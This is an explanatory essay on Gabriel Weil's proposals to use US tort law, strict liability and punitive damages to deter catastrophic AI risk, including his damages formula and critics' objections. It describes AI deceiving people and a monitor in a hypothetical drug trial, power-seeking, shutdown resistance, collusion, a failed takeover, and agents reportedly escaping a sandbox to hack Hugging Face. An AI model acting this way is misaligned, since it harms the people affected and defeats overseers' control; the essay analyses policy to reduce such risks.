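# Gabriel Weil's EA Forum and LessWrong posts on tort law and AI risk

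## What Weil posted, and the two gaps he saw in existing law

Gabriel Weil is a professor at Touro University Law Center who studies legal liability for harm from artificial intelligence. In February 2024 he published a pair of posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, discussion sites where many readers think advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone. Weil argued that US tort law, which lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it for money, gives AI developers too little reason to avoid such a catastrophe. He proposed changes that would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, when a smaller accident has occurred but the courts still function and the developer is still able to pay.

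Before turning to AI, Weil worked on environmental policy for the Climate Leadership Council and the White House Council on Environmental Quality, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Gabriel Weil* profile. He joined Touro in 2022 and teaches torts there. He received a grant for his AI research from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, according to Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*.

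### The posts and their readers

Weil made the legal argument in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), which he posted on LessWrong on 13 February and also on the EA Forum. In a follow-up on 19 February, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gave a formula for calculating the damages and asked technical researchers to help estimate its terms. Both posts condense an 80-page law review draft, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which took him about six months. The draft also covers matters the posts leave out, such as how courts should value a lost life and whether part of the damages should go into an AI safety fund.

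The posts drew little attention on the forums. On 29 February, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann linked to both in a LessWrong post, *Post series on "Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI"* (2024). It received 42 points and one comment, in which a reader wondered whether the idea was "so obviously good it's rarely discussed". Weil's first post drew five comments on the EA Forum and a somewhat longer discussion on LessWrong, where most of the substantive objections are. His follow-up had 18 points, and its EA Forum thread consists of an automatic summary and a one-line correction from Weil, who was offering to help researchers find funding, not asking for any. A Vox article by Dylan Matthews and a long podcast interview that April covered Weil's ideas more fully.

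### How tort law is supposed to work

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which one private party can sue another. Weil's examples in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) include car accidents, punches in the face, faulty products and medical malpractice. A plaintiff who wins normally gets compensatory damages, which is money to make up for the harm. In theory, the payment is large enough that the plaintiff would be indifferent between being injured and compensated and never being injured. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish the defendant or deter similar conduct.

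Weil cares mostly about how the prospect of paying damages changes people's behaviour beforehand. Someone deciding whether to drive to work will consider the fuel and the time, because the driver bears those costs, but the danger to pedestrians falls on other people. Economists call this kind of cost a negative externality, and markets tend to produce too much of whatever generates one because the price leaves part of the cost out. If drivers must pay for the people they hit, they have a reason to consider that danger too, and a sensible driver skips some unnecessary trips and stops texting at the wheel. Similarly, if an AI company sells a customer a system that injures a third person, neither the company nor the customer has to take that person into account unless someone can make the company pay.

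Weil usually contrasts AI with greenhouse gases, an externality that lawsuits handle poorly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) points out that anyone can measure a ton of carbon dioxide and economists can roughly estimate the damage an extra ton does, but it is extremely difficult to trace a particular climate harm to a particular emission. A tax therefore suits greenhouse gases. He thinks AI is roughly the reverse. Nobody can say with much precision how much risk a given decision by a laboratory adds, so a tax would be hard to set. But when an AI system injures someone, investigators can often trace the injury to that system and to the people who trained and deployed it.

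Weil allows that the tracing will be imperfect. He says, for example, that no one could sue over AI-generated political disinformation, or sue a company whose openly released model helped its competitors catch up and so pushed a rival into a careless launch. His case for liability is therefore strongest for accidents and misuse in which an identifiable system injures identifiable people.

### The problem of proof

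Under negligence, the ordinary rule in US tort law, a defendant is liable only if the plaintiff proves a failure to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that people harmed by AI will find this extremely hard to prove. A plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer did not take and that would have prevented the injury. But no one yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe, so often there will be no established technique to point to. Not building or not deploying the system would have prevented the injury, but Weil says current law does not count that as a reasonable precaution.

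In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines running someone over in his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other road users. He expects courts to treat AI the same way. Suppose OpenAI puts a model through the standard fine-tuning, safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and a criminal then gets around the safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

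Negligence law therefore mostly rewards companies for doing what other careful companies already do. It gives them little reason to look for safety methods that do not exist yet, or to wait six months until someone finds them.

Weil thinks fault will be hard to prove, and Geistfeld reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many tort scholars have reached a similar conclusion. Geistfeld attributes the difficulty to the opacity of AI decision-making, whereas Weil attributes it to the narrowness of what courts examine. The critics think the difficulty is manageable. An EA Forum post against strict liability from later in 2024, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider...*, points to courts that have handled complex engineering evidence about the safety of a chainsaw, and favours making the developer disprove fault.

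In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan considers a chatbot that actively encourages a user to commit suicide. He thinks the family could probably prove negligence given enough time and effort, but he would have courts spare them much of the expense by letting a jury infer negligence from the chatbot's behaviour. The jury might infer, for example, that the developer released the model knowing of a serious risk. If releasing a model can itself be negligent, the rule Weil describes is less firm than he makes it sound. Still, an inference from flagrant misbehaviour would not help the victims of the scam much, because the model failed there only after a determined criminal worked at it.

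### The problem of collection

Even if courts solved the problem of proof and every developer paid in full whenever a victim could collect, Weil thinks developers' incentives would still be much too weak, because under what he calls plausible assumptions most of the expected harm from AI lies in events after which no victim could collect. These include extinction, a disaster that left people alive but stopped the courts from functioning, and one that cost far more than the developer and its insurers could pay.

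A small calculation shows how this works, with figures chosen for simplicity. Take a developer that has $10 billion in all, counting its assets and its insurance. If it causes harm H, it loses H or $10 billion, whichever is smaller. A harm of $10 billion ruins it. A harm of $1 trillion, a hundred times as large, also ruins it, and costs it nothing more. What matters for decisions made in advance is each loss multiplied by its probability:

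| Harm to others | Probability | Expected harm to others | Expected loss to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 1 in 10 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $10 million |

The developer has the same financial reason to guard against each of these risks, though the last is a hundred times worse for everyone else. A $50 million precaution that removed the trillion-dollar risk entirely would be worthwhile for society, since it would cost a twentieth of the expected harm, but it would leave the developer $40 million worse off.

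One LessWrong commenter thought the prospect of bankruptcy would deter companies enough, or would at least prevent a repeat of the same harm. But a company that puts its chance of bankruptcy at one in a thousand will discount the penalty accordingly, and preventing a repeat doesn't help if the first harm was bad enough. Another commenter suggested joint and several liability, which lets a plaintiff collect the whole award from any one of several responsible parties. Weil replied that this would raise the largest collectable award by less than a factor of ten, and would do nothing if no one were left to sue.

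The weak point is the premise that *most* of the expected harm is of this kind. The posts do not argue for it at length, and it depends on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is. The gap will look small to a reader who puts the chance near zero, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster outweighs a great many ordinary accidents.

### What counts as uninsurable

Weil describes a harm as practically compensable if a plaintiff could actually win an award for it and collect the money. He calls the risk of any larger harm "uninsurable risk", whether bankruptcy, the collapse of the courts or human extinction would prevent collection. The term is a little misleading because it makes extinction sound like an insurance problem, but it does set a definite boundary.

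The threshold depends partly on the insurance market. Weil told Filan that, as he understood it, current policies top out at around $10 billion, although his draft had used a threshold of $1 trillion. Filan noted that US regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, so $10 billion would cover about a thousand deaths. Weil agreed with the order of magnitude but said that tort awards for a death tend to be somewhat lower, largely because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. He would like to see that fixed. At Filan's rate, the million deaths that Weil often uses as an example would come to $10 trillion, far above both figures.

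Weil would start with a low threshold and let developers raise it. A company that could show it had a $100 billion policy would owe only compensatory damages for harms up to that amount. When an EA Forum commenter asked whether insuring the risks would make a difference, Weil similarly replied that if a risk is insurable, "then we don't need punitive damages" to deal with it, because the developer already expects to pay compensation if the harm occurs. The punitive damages therefore substitute for compensation that no one could collect, and don't depend on how shocking the accident was or how badly the company behaved.

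### The remedies, and how sure Weil was of them

To address the problem of proof, Weil proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. US courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. For the problem of collection, he wants to expand punitive damages so that a developer whose system does a compensable harm also pays for the uninsurable risk it ran, even without the malice or recklessness that courts now require. His third remedy is compulsory insurance, in amounts that rise with the system's dangerous capabilities. Harvard Law School's announcement of his February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, lists the same three measures.

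Weil's posts are mainly about US law, as he confirmed after a British commenter raised the difference on the EA Forum. The commenter said that UK law makes little use of punitive damages and aims almost entirely to put the injured person back where they were. On LessWrong, Weil encouraged specialists in other legal systems to do the same analysis for theirs.

Writers on these forums often open with an "epistemic status", a note on how far readers should trust what follows. In his, Weil said he was "highly confident" of his account of existing US tort law and its limits, which he said other scholars and analysts disputed only on the margin. He called his proposals for changing the law "much more controversial". He wrote that most of the objections came from people who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk or that the reforms were politically possible, and did not address whether someone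 who accepts the risk should support the scheme.

That was his impression in early 2024, and it needs some correction now. Ramakrishnan takes the dangers seriously and considers government regulation of frontier AI "urgently required", but he still objects to strict liability on the merits. A model that can find weaknesses in software may help some attackers while helping defenders more. Strict liability makes its developer pay for the attacks without counting the benefit to defenders, whereas a court applying negligence can weigh both. Weil had already answered an argument of this kind in August 2024. He wrote that if AI development benefits outsiders, governments should pay for those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than excuse developers from liability for part of the harm they cause.

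## How the punitive damages would be calculated

When a developer decides whether to train or deploy a system, Weil wants the damages it expects to pay to roughly equal the harm it expects to cause. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he explains which accidents should lead to punitive damages for the uninsurable risk and how much each plaintiff should receive.

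### The drug trial

Weil's example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system has trouble recruiting people honestly, but instead of reporting this to its human supervisors, it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them become seriously ill and sue. When Weil retold the story in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, he added that the system also fooled a less capable but more trusted AI that was monitoring it.

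A court can value the patients' injuries in the usual way. But the deception suggests that the system is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers and operators intended. Weil told Filan that it had learned the goal of completing the study without learning the limits on how to do so. He thinks everyone other than the patients was partly lucky that the system revealed its misalignment in one drug trial. Perhaps its goals didn't extend beyond the trial, or it had a short time horizon, or it understood too little of its situation to wait for a better opportunity. The developers probably could not have counted on any of this, since they presumably thought the system was aligned when they deployed it. Weil allows that if they could show they had been very confident its goals were narrow, they may not have risked anything very bad.

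The patients' lawsuits are a sensible place to charge the developer for the larger risk, partly because nobody can sue after an extinction. Weil also argues that a developer that expects to pay heavily whenever its systems deceive and injure people will work on making them honest, which by default should also make a catastrophe less likely. If deploying the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy, spread across the cases connected with that risk.

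### The formula

Weil calculates each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages, S, as follows:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that no victim could collect on, which is the size of the uninsurable risk in dollars.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct that victims could collect on.
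- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

The elasticities measure how far precautions that reduce a plaintiff's expected harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Suppose a precaution would have halved the plaintiff's expected harm. If it would also have halved the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If it would have cut that risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2, because 10% is a fifth of 50%. A plaintiff whose injury has a high elasticity gets a larger share than one who suffered equal harm from an injury with a lower elasticity.

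The following figures are illustrative and are not Weil's. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, about the value US regulators use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, N is $80 billion. Suppose the system in the drug trial injures two groups of patients and does exactly as much harm as anyone would have expected. The first group suffers $60 million of harm because the system miscalculated doses. Fixing those mistakes would do little to reduce the risk of extinction, so the elasticity is 0.2. The second group suffers $40 million of harm because the system deceived them, and the elasticity for that harm is 1.

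CT is $100 million. Weighting each elasticity by the harm it applies to gives an EA of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52. The shares are then:

- dosing errors: $80 billion × 0.6 × (0.2 / 0.52) = about $18.5 billion
- deception: $80 billion × 0.4 × (1 / 0.52) = about $61.5 billion

The patients whom the system deceived suffered 40% of the harm and receive about 77% of the punitive damages. The two shares add up to N, as they should, but only because EA is weighted by harm. Weil writes only "average elasticity", but he presumably means the weighted average. A simple average of 0.2 and 1 is 0.6, which would produce shares of $16 billion and about $53.3 billion and leave more than $10 billion of the risk uncharged.

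Dividing both elasticities by ten, to 0.02 and 0.1, does not change the punitive damages, because EA falls by the same factor. The formula shifts damages towards accidents with higher elasticities, but it does not reduce the total when every accident is only weakly connected with the catastrophe. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil said that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. He wanted the formula to weight elasticity heavily because developers might otherwise prevent the accidents and leave the larger danger in place. The formula as he wrote it does not exclude accidents with a weak connection, so a court would need a separate test to do so.

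### Expected harm or actual harm?

Weil defines CT as *expected* compensable harm. Later in the same post, he writes that a misaligned system will presumably come off the market once its misalignment is revealed, so finding CT means estimating how much harm the system "has actually done". Expected and actual harm were equal in the example above, but in general they differ by a large amount.

Suppose that at deployment there was a 10% chance of an accident costing $100 million, and a 90% chance of no compensable harm at all. The expected compensable harm was $10 million. If the accident happens, the actual harm is $100 million. With N still at $80 billion:

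| | CT as expected harm | CT as harm actually done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CT | $10 million | $100 million |
| Punitive damages if the accident happens | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| Expected punitive damages at deployment | $80 billion | $8 billion |
| The same, after the developer halves the chance of the accident | $80 billion | $4 billion |

Weil claims that a developer who reduces CT without reducing N will lower its compensatory damages but not its expected punitive damages, unless it eliminates compensable harm altogether. The last row shows that this holds only when CT is expected harm. Halving the chance of the accident then doubles the award if the accident does happen, and the expected payout remains equal to N. When CT is actual harm, the developer can halve its expected payout by making the accident rarer, even if the catastrophe remains as likely as before. (Making the accident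 smaller but equally likely would not help it under either definition.)

Weil described to Filan a bet in which a company has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. He called it a bad bet for the world but a good one for the company. The company's expected gain is $50 billion, and the expected harm is $80 billion at the values used here. Expected punitive damages of $80 billion would lead the company to turn the bet down, but expected damages of $8 billion would still leave it with an expected net gain of $42 billion.

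Weil's later articles don't make clear which definition he intends. In the *Centerpiece* article, he imagines 100 patients who each suffer $100,000 of harm, and a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The uninsurable risk is worth $2 billion, and he awards each patient $20 million of it. This calculation divides N by the harm actually done, so it makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if such an accident was certain to happen. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, however, Weil writes that if there are 1,000 "warning shots" (smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger) for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. That works only if the award grows as accidents become rarer, as it does when N is divided by expected harm. The developer then pays a thousandth of the catastrophe's full cost for each of the thousand accidents.

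Only the expected-harm definition does what Weil wants, but the awards can be too large to collect. In the example, the developer would owe $800 billion, eighty times the amount that current insurance policies cover (about $10 billion). A developer that could pay only $10 billion would face an expected cost of $1 billion, an eightieth of N. It would have no financial reason to care whether its system's chance of causing extinction was one in a million or one in 80 million.

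This brings back the problem that punitive damages were meant to solve. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists that problem among the limits of tort law. Newer kinds of insurance would not raise the limit much initially. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if an AI disaster occurs. Reti and Weil estimate that five large developers could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within some years.

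### Estimating the uninsurable risk

Juries routinely estimate a plaintiff's compensatory damages, so CP poses no new difficulty. Weil thinks CT should not be too hard to estimate either, but he says this while treating CT as harm that has already happened. If CT is expected harm, the jury must also estimate how likely the accident looked beforehand. A jury that puts the chance at 5% when it was 10% will set the award at twice what it should be.

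N is harder to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators consider each path by which the system might cause a catastrophe, whether through misalignment or misuse. They would use one set of tests to estimate the probability that the system could follow the path, and another to estimate the probability that it would if it could. If they put the first at 1% and the second at one in 10,000, the chance of a catastrophe by that path is one in a million. Multiplying each path's probability by the harm it would cause, then adding the results, gives a lower bound for N, since some paths will go untested. Weil also suggests looking for more general warning signs, such as a tendency to seek power, resist being shut down or collude with other AI systems.

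The least likely outcomes can account for most of the total. In an example Weil gave Filan, a system has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. An expert witness who thought the extinction risk was one in a billion would put the second figure at $80 million, and one who thought it was one in a thousand would put it at $80 trillion.

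N must also be what a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of training or deployment, using the information the developer had or should have had. Weil would let evaluators use the accident to decide which paths to study, but not to revise the probabilities, because the developer didn't have that evidence when it made its decision. An accident makes it more likely that the system was misaligned all along, but less likely that this system will go on to cause a catastrophe, because someone will probably recall and retrain it.

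This rule is in tension with one of Weil's main arguments for liability. In the *Centerpiece* article, he says that juries will be better informed than regulators because they will know that the system failed and how. But if they cannot use the failure to revise the probabilities, they lose much of that advantage. Weil replied to Filan that a jury can update on the failure as long as it does not "over-update", because how a system fails can be evidence of what its developer should have known. That seems right for a failure that ordinary testing would have revealed, but less helpful for one that surprised everybody.

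Weil asked AI safety researchers to develop ways of estimating both N and the elasticities. Filan said that most of this work would help with any approach to governing AI, but that researchers might not already have been considering the elasticities. Weil's question was roughly how much the uninsurable risk falls if a developer spends $1 million to reduce the risk of a particular harm by 20%, and how that compares with a typical harm the system might cause.

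The answer depends on how the developer spends the million. Weil gives the example of a model that shows signs of misalignment in testing. Its developer could cheaply train away the specific behaviour testers noticed, which would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. It could also roll the model back and retrain it, or wait for better tools. The first option might prevent the accident without reducing N, whereas the others might reduce both N and the risk of the accident. The elasticity therefore depends on the precaution as well as the injury, and Weil's comment about the most cost-effective precautions suggests that experts would have to agree on which those are.

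### What evaluations can supply now

Researchers have since built models of the general kind Weil wanted. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides AI risk into scenarios. For each one, analysts estimate how often someone or something starts the chain of events, how likely the chain is to be completed, and how much harm would result. According to the same paper, most developers' safety frameworks only set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test whether a model has reached them. This would help a court somewhat in estimating the first of Weil's two probabilities, but little in estimating the second.

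A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to AI-assisted hacking. Its numbers come from a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates over several rounds, and from an experiment with language models that simulate experts. Hacking is a relatively favourable case because researchers can learn from past attacks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an efficient way to estimate the probability that a model produces harmful outputs. That probability bears more directly on what a system would do, although a harmful output is usually several steps away from a catastrophe.

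There is much less evidence about the risks that make up most of N. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), data on unlikely but very severe events may be sparse or absent. Analysts may then have to rely on expert judgment, whose limits for advanced AI remain underexplored. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list all the relevant events, which supports Weil's description of his total as a lower bound.

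Insurers have the same difficulty. *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*, by the reinsurer Gen Re, describes an insurer with 10,000 policyholders, 4,000 of whom use the same AI coding assistant. An attacker corrupts the assistant's model so that it recommends code with a backdoor. With a limit of $2 million on each policy, the insurer can lose at most $8 billion. But no such event appears in any insurer's records, so Gen Re considers the probability impossible to estimate. The maximum loss helps an insurer decide how much cover to sell, but a jury using Weil's formula would need the expected loss.

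Weil's later work has a similar gap. Reti and Weil call the probability of a catastrophe that their bonds would cover "highly uncertain". They assume an expected loss of 2% of the invested money a year and allow investors an additional return of four to six times that, partly because the risk is so new. They think tests by organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute could eventually feed into an index of each developer's riskiness. An index that ranks developers would be enough to charge the riskier ones more, but calculating punitive damages with Weil's formula requires a probability.

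Liability may also reduce the information available. In an abstract on The ALI Adviser, a legal website, Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Weil's definition of N partly addresses this, because it includes what the developer *should* have known. A company could not avoid punitive damages just by declining to run an obvious test, although a court might struggle to determine what the test would have found.

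### Could a jury do it?

Filan worried that juries might just do what felt right, or punish the richer party. Weil replied that awards for pain and suffering are already "pretty black box", and that juries settle on them after hearing from experts on both sides. He expects the same here: one expert might testify that the accident had little to do with any catastrophe, and another that it came very close to causing one. He said the jury doesn't have to be accurate in each case, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Rough estimates are enough as long as they are not systematically too high or too low.

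In the *Centerpiece* article, a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, Weil added that any programme for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of how large the risk is. A regulator deciding how strict to be also has to make this estimate, at least implicitly, and earlier than a court does. Weil told Filan that the regulator also needs to know which precautions would work, whereas a court can leave that to the developer.

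I think this is a good answer to anyone who prefers regulation because the risk is hard to estimate.

It is weaker as a defence of the formula. A regulator can require a precaution after concluding that the risk is above a certain level, but the punitive damages are proportional to N, so an estimate of N that is ten times too high makes them ten times too high.

Experiments also suggest that juries find this kind of task difficult. In *Assessing Punitive Damages (with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law)*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1998) found that people largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was, but much less on how many dollars to award. Jurors using Weil's formula would still have to set a dollar amount, although they would have a calculation to follow, while the usual instructions give them very little guidance.

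Weil would not be troubled by inconsistent awards if they were correct on average. But mock jurors who know an accident happened tend to exaggerate how risky the conduct looked beforehand, which would push N upwards. In the other direction, even unbiased errors can leave a developer paying too little on average, because it can't pay more than it has. Suppose the correct award is $8 billion, and juries return $1 billion half the time and $15 billion the other half. The average award is correct, but a developer with $10 billion would pay either $1 billion or $10 billion, an average of $5.5 billion.

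### Hanson's simpler formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a formula that does not ask juries to estimate the risk. *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks there should be many near misses for each full disaster, because foom requires so many specific things to happen. He would make developers strictly liable for those near misses, require them to carry insurance, and set higher damages the closer the miss came to disaster. He is less worried about foom than some people are, and wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk turned out to be low.

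His formula is D = (M + H) × F^k, where D is the damages, H is the victims' harm, and M and F are numbers that policymakers choose in advance. (Hanson writes N for the exponent, which has nothing to do with Weil's N.) The exponent k counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
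- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from others

The system in the drug trial acted as an agent and deceived people, so k is at least 2. If the harm were $10 million, and M were set at $10 million and F at 10 for illustration, the developer would owe $2 billion. If the jury also found that the system could do a wide range of tasks, the amount would rise to $20 billion.

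Weil told Filan that he saw the value of a fixed formula but found this one fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight, and many of the conditions are matters of degree. A jury would still have to decide how to treat a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving", and with these numbers that decision would change the damages tenfold. Hanson's formula also mostly shifts the problem of estimating the risk to policymakers, who need some idea of the danger to choose M and F sensibly.

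Filan suggested, as a compromise, that researchers spend a year looking for a simple rule that came close to Weil's formula and left juries little discretion. Weil thought this would be very valuable. He said judges were unlikely to make the rule binding, but an expert witness could present it to a jury, and a legislature could write it into a statute. He did not think researchers were technically able to produce such a rule yet.

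## Whether damages can deter a disaster that ends the courts

Weil wants a developer to pay for a possible catastrophe when the victims of a smaller accident sue it. This will affect the developer's decisions only if three things are true:

- The developer expects an accident that leaves people able to sue before any catastrophe happens.
- The precautions that prevent such accidents also reduce the risk of the catastrophe.
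- The developer believes that courts will award the damages and that plaintiffs will manage to collect them.

Commenters on the forums questioned each of these, and Weil conceded a good deal in his replies.

### Whether a warning shot comes first

One LessWrong commenter worried that tort law would discourage only "small" incidents, and only when the company responsible could not gain control of the future before the courts decided the case. The commenter expected the case to be enormous and complicated, with the government and the economy still struggling with the aftermath. Weil agreed with a version of this concern, replying that liability can deter a large disaster only if smaller, more likely incidents are associated with it. The scheme would therefore work poorly where such incidents are rare, or where the people running AI companies expect them to be. He wasn't sure that any politically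 viable policy would do much about such risks.

Punitive damages deter companies that expect to pay them, even if no court has yet awarded any. Weil told Filan that ideally companies would try so hard to avoid punitive damages that no court ever would. He thought a high probability of one warning shot per dangerous system would be enough. Filan said ten would be much better than one, because some victims never sue and a single jury is unpredictable. Weil agreed, "at the risk of seeming callous" about the people harmed.

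How likely the warning shot has to be depends on how much the developer can pay. In one of Weil's examples, a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe makes the uninsurable risk worth $2 billion. Suppose that the developer can pay at most $100 billion, and that at most one warning shot will occur. To charge for the whole risk, a court must award $2 billion divided by the chance of the warning shot:

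| Chance of a warning shot | Punitive damages needed | Punitive damages collected | Expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $20 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 2% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.1% | $2 trillion | $100 billion | $100 million |

The scheme works down to 2%. At 0.1%, where the catastrophe is twice as likely as the warning shot, the developer expects to pay only a twentieth of what it should.

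Filan suspected that very capable systems might be like this, either behaving well or doing something terrible and getting away with it, with little in between. Weil answered that a failed takeover could also be a warning shot. He imagined a system that scams people online to build up resources, and perhaps takes over the server it runs on, before someone shuts it down. A system might act too early because further training could change its goals if it waited. He also thought that even if one system had no near misses, a slightly different one probably would, so developers would still have some reason for caution. But he admitted that he did not know how likely different kinds of harm were, or whether some kinds of failure came without near misses. In August 2024 he wrote that he saw no strong reason to think warning shots unlikely, which is a weaker claim than having a reason to expect them.

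### The incidents of July 2026

Some evidence on this comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated among themselves. The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

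This incident looks a lot like the warning shots Weil had in mind. The system did something its developer did not want, the harm was survivable, and investigators could trace it to a company that was still in business. It is evidence against the view that AI systems would go straight from good behaviour to catastrophe.

A catastrophe might not be preceded by an incident like this one, because a system could wait for a better opportunity and leave no such trace. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Even when there is a warning shot, tort damages require a plaintiff. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If an agent escapes inside its developer's own systems and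 injures nobody else, no outsider has a tort claim, however alarming the escape.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's Office said in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is close to Weil's own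 complaint about externalities.

The remedies California seeks are quite different from Weil's, though. The state wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, and court orders that would change how OpenAI operates. None of these depends on the probability of a catastrophe. To reach the $2 billion in Weil's example through penalties alone, the state would have to prove 400,000 violations by each defendant. The suit therefore shows that an AI incident with modest damage can lead to serious litigation over the larger danger, but it does not test Weil's approach to damages.

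### Removing the warning and leaving the danger

If developers do expect warning shots, they might find ways to prevent them that don't reduce the risk of catastrophe. On LessWrong, Weil called this "a potential Goodhart problem", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Compensable accidents are useful to Weil because they indicate a larger risk, but damages give companies a reason to prevent the accidents whether or not doing so reduces that risk.

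Weil answered that his formula gives heavy weight to elasticity. This weighting helps when a developer is choosing which accidents to prevent. If deception carries much larger damages than dosing errors, the developer will work on deception first. The weighting helps less when the developer is choosing how to prevent an accident, because training away only the deception that people notice may cost much less than making the model honest.

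The table above also shows that developers are tempted to hide the danger once the award exceeds what they can pay. If courts divide the uninsurable risk by the chance of a warning shot, a developer that cuts this chance from 10% to 2% saves nothing in expected punitive damages, because the award rises fivefold. But a developer that cuts it from 2% to 0.1% saves $1.9 billion in expectation, even if the catastrophe remains just as likely, because it can't pay the larger award. No weighting of elasticities will remove this temptation.

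The commenter who had raised the worry about small incidents wanted a policy that did not discourage early warning shots where disaster would otherwise follow. Weil's scheme cannot easily do that, because it makes companies pay damages for warning shots. In August 2024 he acknowledged that the cheapest precautions against ordinary harm might not reduce the uninsurable risk correspondingly. He said other policies might be necessary in that case, but again saw no strong reason to expect it.

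### Whether the developer expects to pay

In their article on the legal site Lawfare, van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harms larger than the company is worth. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. They would use regulation to fill the gap.

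Weil agreed that this was true of existing law but argued that it wasn't true of tort law as such, because courts could award damages for the risk of catastrophe in near-miss cases. His reply works when the catastrophe is very large but very unlikely. A company that could never pay $1 trillion might well be able to pay $2 billion for a 0.2% chance of causing that harm. But Weil told Filan that if a system had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, even the near-miss damages would be too big to collect. So the limit that van der Merwe and colleagues describe still exists, and it matters most for the most dangerous systems.

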